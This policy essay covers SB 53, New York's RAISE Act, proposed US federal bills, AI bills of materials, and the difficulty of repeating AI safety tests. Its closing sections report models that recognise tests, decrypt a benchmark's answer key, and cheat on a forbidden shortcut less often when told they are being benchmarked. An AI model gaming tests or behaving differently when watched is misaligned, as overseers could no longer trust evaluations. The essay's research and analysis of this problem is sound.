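California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

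Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A smaller developer could provide this information in a few lines without reporting any tests. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own framework.

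Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer complies if it includes this information in a system card or model card. Companies that already wrote long cards therefore had little new to write, but the timing requirements changed. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model, a delay that SB 53 would now forbid for a model above the threshold. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a "frontier" model, but developers can no longer choose their own definition of that term. Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the release was "experimental", is harder to judge. The act exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but that description would hardly fit a model open to everyone.

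Large developers must also publish a framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and they must follow it. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

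"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. This excludes the uneven error rates that first prompted model cards. It also excludes training data, although a separate California law, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026.

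The biggest change from voluntary practice is that SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban covers more than the documents the act requires, so a blog post could violate it, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Some cases could be difficult to decide. In August, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. A court might think the statement left out too much, but a company that published its honest best guess would have a strong defence.

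Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Few developers had done this with their voluntary cards. CISA introduced a similar rule for SBOMs in 2026.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine under this clause. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

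### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then amended it to resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendment replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

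New York still differs in who supervises developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules, so it may be able to specify in more detail what developers report without waiting for the legislature. California's act gives no agency a general power to write rules. Under New York's act, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the department, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul's office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

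Neither the California nor the New York law requires outside audits, though earlier versions of both did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that RAISE would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The CalMatters page shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. The privacy professionals' association IAPP calls third-party audits the main feature that distinguishes SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, from the California and New York laws.

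| Question | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds as in California |
| What must developers write? | Technical documentation, information for customers and a training summary, plus risk assessments for the largest models | A transparency report, plus a framework from large developers | A transparency report, plus a framework from large developers |
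| Who receives it? | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The public, with internal-use summaries and incident reports going to the state | The public, with incident reports going to the state |
| Is it public? | Only the training summary must be | Mostly, with redactions | Mostly, with redactions |
| When must it change? | Continuously, and under the Code at least every six months for the most capable models | With each new or substantially modified model, and within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Largely as in California |
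| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Filings and complaints so far

More than twenty companies signed the EU's Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories' model reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot count them or compare them with the public cards.

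California's public filings are easier to find. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to comply with it. The company also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go further than the law. It has good reason to separate them, since it can change a voluntary policy faster. But the separation also means that a promise in the older policy doesn't automatically become enforceable by the state.

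The first public complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported the dispute that month. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its operators' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

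Before 2026, this dispute would have been about whether a company had kept its word. Now the attorney general could take it to court, though the Midas Project could not. The court would still have to judge OpenAI against a rule the company wrote itself, and violations of an ambiguous rule are hard to prove.

Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymised totals until January 1, 2027. Those totals will show how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not which developers' models were involved.

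### Bills in Congress

Federal law could replace all of these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act.

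The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the published framework and the definition of catastrophic risk, but adds two kinds of outside check. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if models they had verified proved inadequately protected.

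All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). At that rate, a report six weeks late could cost a developer up to $42 million. Under SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million if the delay counted as one violation.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, also relied on outside evaluators but had less demanding requirements for them. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

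Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The prediction is plausible, because the developer chooses the auditor and has little reason to choose a strict one. Developers would also pay FRONTIER's auditors, but those that assessed the largest developers would hold a licence that they could lose.

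Both bills would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The override matters more in Anthropic's draft, because under it neither the states nor the Commerce Department could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Cimino added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law.

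By early December the proposals had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to run tests themselves instead of reading about them. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

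None of these bills is law, and most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so developers may have auditors before Congress decides what an audit should cover.

### Who sets the standard

California's legislature wrote existing practice into law because it found that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A law can make lagging developers publish, and do so on the day of release instead of weeks later. It also stops a company from dropping candid results when a competitor publishes less. Because good developers already write these documents, the law creates little extra work for them.

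One objection to SB 53 is that it lets developers set their own standard. It requires a large developer to describe how it defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but not to adopt any particular limit. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The first can be fined for breaking its promise, while the second has promised so little that it can hardly break it. The law therefore gives both a reason to write vaguely. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the enacted version requires them to describe how they "approach" the subject.

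The federal software attestations did better on this point. Producers also wrote these about themselves, but they had to attest to practices that NIST had chosen. An SBOM likewise has minimum fields that its author cannot change. If Alder could have chosen which components counted, it could easily have produced a complete list.

Publishing the frameworks limits the damage somewhat, because anyone can compare them and a developer that weakens its own must disclose the change and its reasons within 30 days. This will deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it may not deter every company. xAI released Grok 4 without safety results despite having signed the Seoul commitments.

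The objection also applies less to the EU, where the AI Office can reject a developer's reasoning and demand changes. The same is true of FRONTIER, the July bill, which would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that large developers would be certified only for following their chosen framework, while the very largest would be judged on whether their safety practices were adequate.

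Somebody would then have to decide what "adequate" means. FRONTIER proposes that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An evaluator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. There is no agreed method for estimating either, so two competent evaluators could read the same tests and reach opposite verdicts. Until there is such a method, a law can more easily punish a developer for a false statement or a late report than for a poor safety standard.

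## Attempts to write a bill of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists a system's models and datasets, and is the most direct adaptation of the SBOM to AI. It mainly records facts, such as whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, rather than judgments on which evaluators can disagree, such as whether the model is safe enough. Both main SBOM formats can already hold an AIBOM, but people still disagree about what it must contain.

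### A model as a component

CycloneDX treats a model as another type of component. Its *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model. The model's entry names the earlier model it is based on and points to a separate entry for the training data.

Suppose Alder Software made WardPlan's rota assistant by taking an existing model, Fernhill Base, and training it further on old hospital rotas. A simplified entry would look like this:

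| CycloneDX field | What it records | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| type | The kind of component | machine-learning-model |
| name | The model's name | rota-assist |
| version | Which release it is | 1.2 |
| pedigree: ancestors | The models it derives from | fernhill-base 3.0 |
| modelCard: task | What it does | text-generation |
| modelCard: datasets | A pointer to the dataset's own entry | old-rotas-2025 |
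| modelCard: quantitativeAnalysis | Test results | 94% of draft rotas met staffing rules |

The pointers record the model's lineage. If researchers found that someone had planted harmful text in old-rotas-2025, the hospital could search for the dataset's name and trace it through rota-assist to WardPlan. For the search to find planted text in Fernhill Base's training data, Fernhill's developer would also need to have listed its datasets.

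SPDX has offered something similar since version 3.0, released in April 2024, which groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's type, training, energy use, limitations and known biases. The Dataset profile covers where data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Alder could combine these with the older profiles for software and licences to describe all of WardPlan in one file.

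### How volunteers extended SPDX

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the SPDX community wrote the two profiles. A working group open to anyone formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, but only 20 had attended more than six.

The group considered 103 possible fields, some of them from model cards. It kept a field only if members agreed it was necessary and they had a way to represent it. The paper gives the final total as 36, only 11 of them compulsory, although its figures for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38.

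The group cut much from its early drafts because practitioners objected to them. Most organisations did not keep such detailed information, and a full record for a self-driving car could have taken up several gigabytes. The group created a single field for documented biases instead of listing every possible form of bias.

The researchers then tested the result in four ways:

- **Laws and standards.** The profiles had a place for 13 of the 14 items that developers must register under two articles of the EU AI Act. The missing item was who took part in testing. These articles concern high-risk systems, not the documents that Article 53 requires for general-purpose models.
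- **Use cases.** The researchers drew 46 requirements from eight earlier studies, and the profiles could represent all of them.
- **Interviews.** Ten practitioners from outside the group said what they would want to know, without seeing the proposed fields. The profiles covered everything except configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed.
- **A company trial.** At a large multinational software company, the fields covered everything on the internal checklists for developers. The team could fill 60% of the fields in existing model cards from an AIBOM. For models from other companies, automated tools could fill 40% of the AIBOM's fields.

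Most of these results show only that the format can hold the information, not that anyone has it. Some of the matches also depend on free-text fields, which programs cannot search reliably. The 40% figure is more informative because Alder would face the same problem with Fernhill Base.

A much larger study suggests how little information is available. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the required fields, but these mostly describe the file itself, as Wang and colleagues had found with ordinary SBOMs. About 73% of the records gave a licence and 39% named a dataset. The records averaged under 20% on the part of the completeness score that covers model-card information, such as limitations and safety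 risks. The tool also has a field for how autonomous a model is, which was empty in every record.

The tool may have missed information on a model's page, so developers may have disclosed somewhat more than this. However, Erfan and colleagues counted fields that had an entry, whether or not the entry was correct. Better tools might help, but Pepe and D'Amici (2026) report in *AIGen* that automatic generators that comply with SPDX's AI profile are still scarce.

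### The G7 list

On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published "minimum elements" for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". The seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, including CISA, wrote the list with the European Commission, and Italy and Germany led the work. The list supplements the ordinary SBOM minimum and groups its fields into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What they record |
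|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, such as its author, signature and date |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system, such as its producer, its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training methods, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
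| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and where to find known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test scores and operating figures such as uptime |

The agencies wrote that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The list may still affect what companies have to provide. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the list overlaps with the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The law firm also expects more customers to ask for AIBOMs in their contracts.

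Practitioners welcomed the list with reservations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats estimated that it covered 80 to 90% of what was needed, but found it weak on what a system does while running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built AIBOM generators, so they would benefit from wider adoption. Allan Friedman, who had run the NTIA process, said more bluntly, "These aren't the minimum elements."

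### Whether the list is a minimum

Friedman expanded on this in June in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), written with Nick Leiserson, a colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They argue that a list whose authors call it "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum. They count 48 fields in the list, although it has 50.

Their argument needs a qualification, because the SBOM minimum elements did not oblige anyone to write an SBOM either. They were a floor only in the sense that a document without the required fields did not count as an SBOM. The G7 agencies only "suggested" including their elements, so Alder could leave out half of them and still call the result an AIBOM, and the hospital would have no agreed definition to cite in objecting. A buyer could still write the whole G7 list into a contract, and Raidman did regard it as a clear baseline.

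The objection that some fields are undefined is stronger. One field covers "security controls", with examples ranging from encryption to unspecified "administrative measures". If one supplier entered a single word and another described twenty safeguards, a program could not compare the two entries. Friedman and Leiserson also single out "model input-output properties" as open-ended. They expect that experts would have to agree on common vocabularies before companies could fill in some of these fields consistently.

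They also object that government experts from the G7 agencies negotiated the list among themselves, without broad public participation or open meetings like NTIA's. The SPDX working group was open to everyone, but its required fields apply only to SPDX files. Friedman and Leiserson say a layer is missing between policy goals and file formats, where companies and customers would agree on which facts an AIBOM must always include.

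### A specification and a duty to keep an inventory

Their remedy has a supply side and a demand side. On the supply side, a neutral non-profit would convene developers, customers, researchers and officials to set the minimum contents of an AIBOM. This role would suit their own institute, so they have some stake in the proposal. As a starting point, their sample legislation has a shorter list of 21 fields, including the name, version, licence and supplier of each model and dataset, and a hash or an equivalent. They warn that some fields, such as a dataset's country of origin or processing history, are harder to record consistently. An AIBOM would also have to include a full SBOM.

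On the demand side, buyers and regulators would immediately require suppliers to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in their AI systems. Suppliers would not have to hand over the inventory or use a particular format, but they would have to be able to work out quickly whether a new risk affected their products. Customers could ask about particular components.

For example, if the planted text was discovered, the hospital could ask Alder whether the rota assistant used the affected dataset. Alder would have to check its inventory and answer, even if only to say that Fernhill's developer had not disclosed its data.

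The payment card industry already requires a software inventory, and the US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles is another precedent. According to Morgan Lewis, the department first proposed that importers and carmakers submit a bill of materials with an annual declaration. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule instead required them to certify that they had checked their supply chains, and to keep supporting records and produce them on request.

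Friedman and Leiserson want both sides to proceed together because each could fail alone:

- Without demand, the talks could become an "academic exercise" with no deadline.
- If governments required AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on the contents, each customer might demand a different version, and companies would be more likely to oppose the whole idea.
- If governments stopped at the inventory, customers would still have to write to every supplier whenever a new threat appeared.

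They therefore treat the inventory as a first phase. Their sample legislation would give an official 540 days to finalise the minimum elements, with help from a working group. Another official would then have 180 days to get purchasing rules updated so that contracts for AI systems require an AIBOM. The whole process would take about two years.

The first phase has the same weakness as OMB's software attestations, because the customer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this and suggest relying on false-claims law, contract law and outside certifiers. But the phase might make the later requirement easier to meet. A supplier that has to answer questions about its components has a reason to buy or build tools for tracking them, and the working group would learn from the supplier's difficulties which fields are realistic.

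### Secret data and changing systems

The biggest gap would be in the records of the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They would keep those fields and have suppliers mark the information as missing, hoping that visible gaps would gradually make secrecy less normal. That might work if some developers filled the fields in and won customers by doing so. If all the leading developers left the same fields blank, a hospital that wanted one of their models could not find one with a more complete record.

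Even the hash may be missing. Alder can compute one for a model it has downloaded, but not for a model that runs on the developer's computers and that Alder uses over the internet. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors without access to the file to mark the hash as unknown. Alder would then have no independent way to tell whether the developer had changed the model but kept its name.

AI systems can also change while they run. The rota assistant might look up staffing rules on a website that changed that morning, pass part of the work to another AI agent that exists for only a few minutes, and act on its reply. An AIBOM could record that the assistant connects to the website, but not what it read there. Friedman and Leiserson therefore say that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's behaviour at a given moment, and they consider the methods for monitoring such systems too new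 to require of everyone.

The G7 agencies considered including a field for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage the system could do if compromised. They left it out because countries might deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules.

### Which safety questions an AIBOM can answer

Model cards and evaluation reports appear in these lists mostly as links. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts model and system cards under "external references", and Friedman and Leiserson put evaluation reports and safety analyses under "supporting model documentation". When CISA revised the SBOM minimum in July 2026, it said model cards could be useful but added no field for them. An AIBOM could therefore be complete and correct while linking to a card that describes no dangerous-capability tests.

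CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for limitations and test results, but a score means little without the test conditions reported under the STREAM standard.

| Question about the rota assistant | Can an AIBOM answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does it contain a model that the developer has withdrawn? | Yes, if the record identifies the model and version |
| Did anyone train it on a dataset that an attacker had altered? | Yes, if Alder and Fernhill's developer both listed their datasets |
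| Is the model file the one that the developer released? | Yes, if Alder has the file and the developer has published a hash |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | No, somebody has to test it |
| Does it behave differently when nobody is watching? | No, somebody has to test and monitor it |
| What did it do with staff records last night? | No, the hospital needs logs |
| Are its safeguards good enough? | No, this is a judgement about test results and acceptable risk |

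Lineage helps somewhat in answering questions about behaviour. If testers found that Fernhill Base gave dangerous advice, an AIBOM would show which products derived from it, so their producers would know to test them. It would not show whether the assistant had the same fault, because Alder's further training might have removed it or made it worse.

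## Which conditions would let AI documents follow the same path

An AIBOM cannot show how the rota assistant behaves, so buyers and regulators still depend on model cards, system cards and evaluation reports. Governments have already made parts of these documents compulsory. It is still unclear whether the requirements will last and whether they will be useful. The history of the SBOM suggests that seven conditions matter to both.

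### Seven conditions from the SBOM record

| Condition | What it helped with | What happened with SBOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed minimum content | Adoption and usefulness | NTIA's volunteers had almost finished a definition when the White House asked for one, and buyers could then see when a field was missing |
| Cheap production by machine | Adoption | Free tools could produce a list quickly, though often not an accurate one |
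| A reader able to act | Usefulness, and probably lasting | FDA reviewers can hold up a device, whereas OMB left each agency to find its own readers |
| A way to check the document against the product | Usefulness | Hospitals had no way to check the lists in 2019, and CISA still does not require a test for missing components |
| Protection for secrets | Adoption, at some cost to usefulness | US and EU law both let manufacturers keep SBOMs from the public |
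| A triggering event | Adoption | The SolarWinds break-in prompted the 2021 executive order |
| A legal basis that outlives one administration | Lasting | Section 524B is still in force, but OMB withdrew its memoranda |

One case cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary, and neither can comparisons within it. H.R. 5793 failed in 2014 despite the Heartbleed flaw. It lacked an agreed definition of an SBOM, but it also required far more of contractors than later rules did, so the missing definition may not be why it failed. Section 524B had several advantages over OMB's memoranda besides its legal form, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

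Some conditions were not necessary for adoption. Governments required SBOMs without making anyone check them against the software, and California passed SB 53 without an agreed format for reporting safety tests. A triggering event can also help bring about a measure that would probably not have prevented it, as SolarWinds did with SBOMs. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a requirement than for predicting whether a legislature will pass it.

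### What research on disclosure rules adds

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in other areas, such as nutrition labels and company accounts, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. In an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) tried to explain why some policies work and others don't.

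They concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both users and disclosers. Users have to notice, understand and act on the information. The discloser then has to notice what users did and have a reason to change. Even accurate information has no effect if either side ignores the other.

Their example of success is Los Angeles County, which in 1997 began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, and they need no training to understand it. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved. Managers noticed these changes in revenue because they are sensitive to even small changes in business.

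State rules on disclosing medical errors in hospitals failed at several points. Investigators often need expert judgement to distinguish an error from other bad outcomes. Few people are present when an error happens, so honest reporting is hard to enforce. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and rely on their doctors, families and friends. Insurance or distance may also leave them little choice of hospital.

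Safety evaluations resemble medical errors more than restaurant hygiene, because it can take an expert to decide whether a model's answer was dangerous, and few outsiders see the tests. Many people also use whichever model their employer or software supplier has chosen. In Los Angeles, public inspectors scored the restaurants, whereas AI developers mostly grade themselves.

These comparisons need some caution because Fung and colleagues studied mature US policies with strong public mandates, so their findings probably make disclosure look more successful than it usually is. Many of the policies were also meant for ordinary consumers, while evaluation reports have specialist readers who can handle more detail.

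The book's chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* describes how support for disclosure policies rises in a crisis and fades as news coverage declines. A few organised companies bear the costs, while the benefits go to many scattered people. Policies tend to improve only if users organise too, or if some companies come to gain from disclosure. Some food manufacturers, for example, supported federal nutrition labels partly to avoid following several state standards.

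AI developers have the same reason to want a single federal rule, and those with good test results may also want their competitors to publish. But companies that help write a rule can weaken it. When Congress required companies to report toxic pollution, a compromise with manufacturers limited which chemicals and companies the law covered, and let companies change their estimation methods without notice. Some of the reductions they later reported were not real decreases in pollution.

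### The three AI documents against the conditions

| Condition | Model card | System card | Evaluation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed minimum content | Partly: the usual sections are well known, but many developers leave them blank | Barely: laws name topics but leave the tests to developers | Partly: researchers have proposed standards, and the EU's Code sets some contents |
| Cheap production by machine | Partly: programs can fill in facts but not limitations | No: people have to write the judgements | Partly: programs can run tests, but people have to design them |
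| A reader able to act | Yes: an engineer choosing a model | Partly: a regulator, but rarely a hospital | Yes, if someone needs it for a particular decision |
| A way to check it | Partly: outsiders can rerun tests on models they can download | Rarely: outsiders see few of the tests | Partly: an evaluator with access can repeat the tests |
| Protection for secrets | Yes: it contains few | Yes: developers redact or omit them | Partly: some details need a confidential reader |
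| A triggering event | No single one | No single one | No single one |
| A legal basis that outlives one administration | Partly: EU law requires similar information | Yes: California and New York have passed laws | Partly: the EU's Code covers some, but developers file them confidentially |

The evaluation report is probably the most likely to get an agreed minimum, because it covers the least. A system card covers so many subjects that even a minimum would be long. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already proposes a minimum for reports on chemical and biological tests, and *EvalCards* (2025) reviews what existing reports leave out and offers a format for evaluations in general. NTIA's volunteers reached agreement by dropping what they could not settle. People writing a minimum for evaluation reports could do the same, starting with facts such as the version tested and the number of attempts, and leaving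 aside how safe a model must be.

Machines already do much of the testing, but a person still has to decide what counts as harm. An SBOM tool can list packfold without any information about hospitals, but whoever tests the rota assistant has to know that disclosing a nurse's sick leave is harmful and disclosing the hospital's address isn't.

For system cards, the difficult condition to meet is having a reader who can use them. A hospital manager deciding whether to switch on the rota assistant needs very little of a card the length of Anthropic's, perhaps only how well the model resists hidden instructions and which safeguards were on during the test. Alder's engineers could use more of it, because they can change the assistant's tools and filters. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement in the card but cannot use the card to stop a release.

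No AI disaster comparable to SolarWinds preceded the laws in the EU, California and New York. A serious accident would probably speed up the bills in Congress, but legislators in a hurry might require whichever document was most readily available, whether or not it could have prevented the accident.

### Repeating a scan and repeating a safety test

If two scanning tools disagree about whether WardPlan contains packfold, an engineer can take the program apart and settle the question. A safety test has no single right answer of this kind. If Alder finds that the rota assistant discloses a staff record in 1% of attempts and the hospital finds 10%, both may have counted correctly, because they tested it under different conditions.

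In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much test conditions affect safety scores. The main experiment had 60,112 scored tests of six leading models, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A smaller experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of them. Removing the answer options raised the safety score by about 5 percentage points on bias and 20 on sycophancy. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so the increase does not show that the models became safer.

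The software around the model, or scaffold, can have a similar effect. One scaffold split each question into parts, gave them to several copies of the model, and combined the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different question from the one the testers chose. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, so a reader cannot correct for a scaffold by subtracting a standard amount.

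Even the scoring rule affects the results. Gringras had another model judge whether answers were refusals, and searching for keywords instead would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some of them. One weakness of the study is that Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software and then tested Opus 4.6 with it. The study also covered everyday faults, not weapons or sabotage, but there is little reason to expect tests of those to give more consistent results.

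Test results also depend on how much effort testers make. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave models transcripts and asked them questions to test whether they could distinguish tests from real use. For each model, it tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the best. Using one fixed set for all models understated their ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Testers who stop at the first set of questions may therefore report that a model lacks an ability it has.

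Unlike scans, tests also become less valid over time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a published web-search test and decrypted its answers. Repeating that test might measure how well a model finds answer keys rather than how well it searches the web.

A developer can also misreport test conditions by mistake. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which an outside partner's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. A report copied from the test plan would have been false. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none as severe. An outsider with only the written report could not have run that search.

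### When a model recognises the test

The most awkward condition is whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.89 means that a model shown one transcript of each kind would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

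These scores measure what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is contradictory.

Some models behave better when they recognise a test. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, two testers could have reported cheating rates that differed by a factor of about five because one of them added a single sentence to the instructions.

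*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The rota assistant might, for example, ignore a privacy warning because it has wrongly inferred that the test measures speed.

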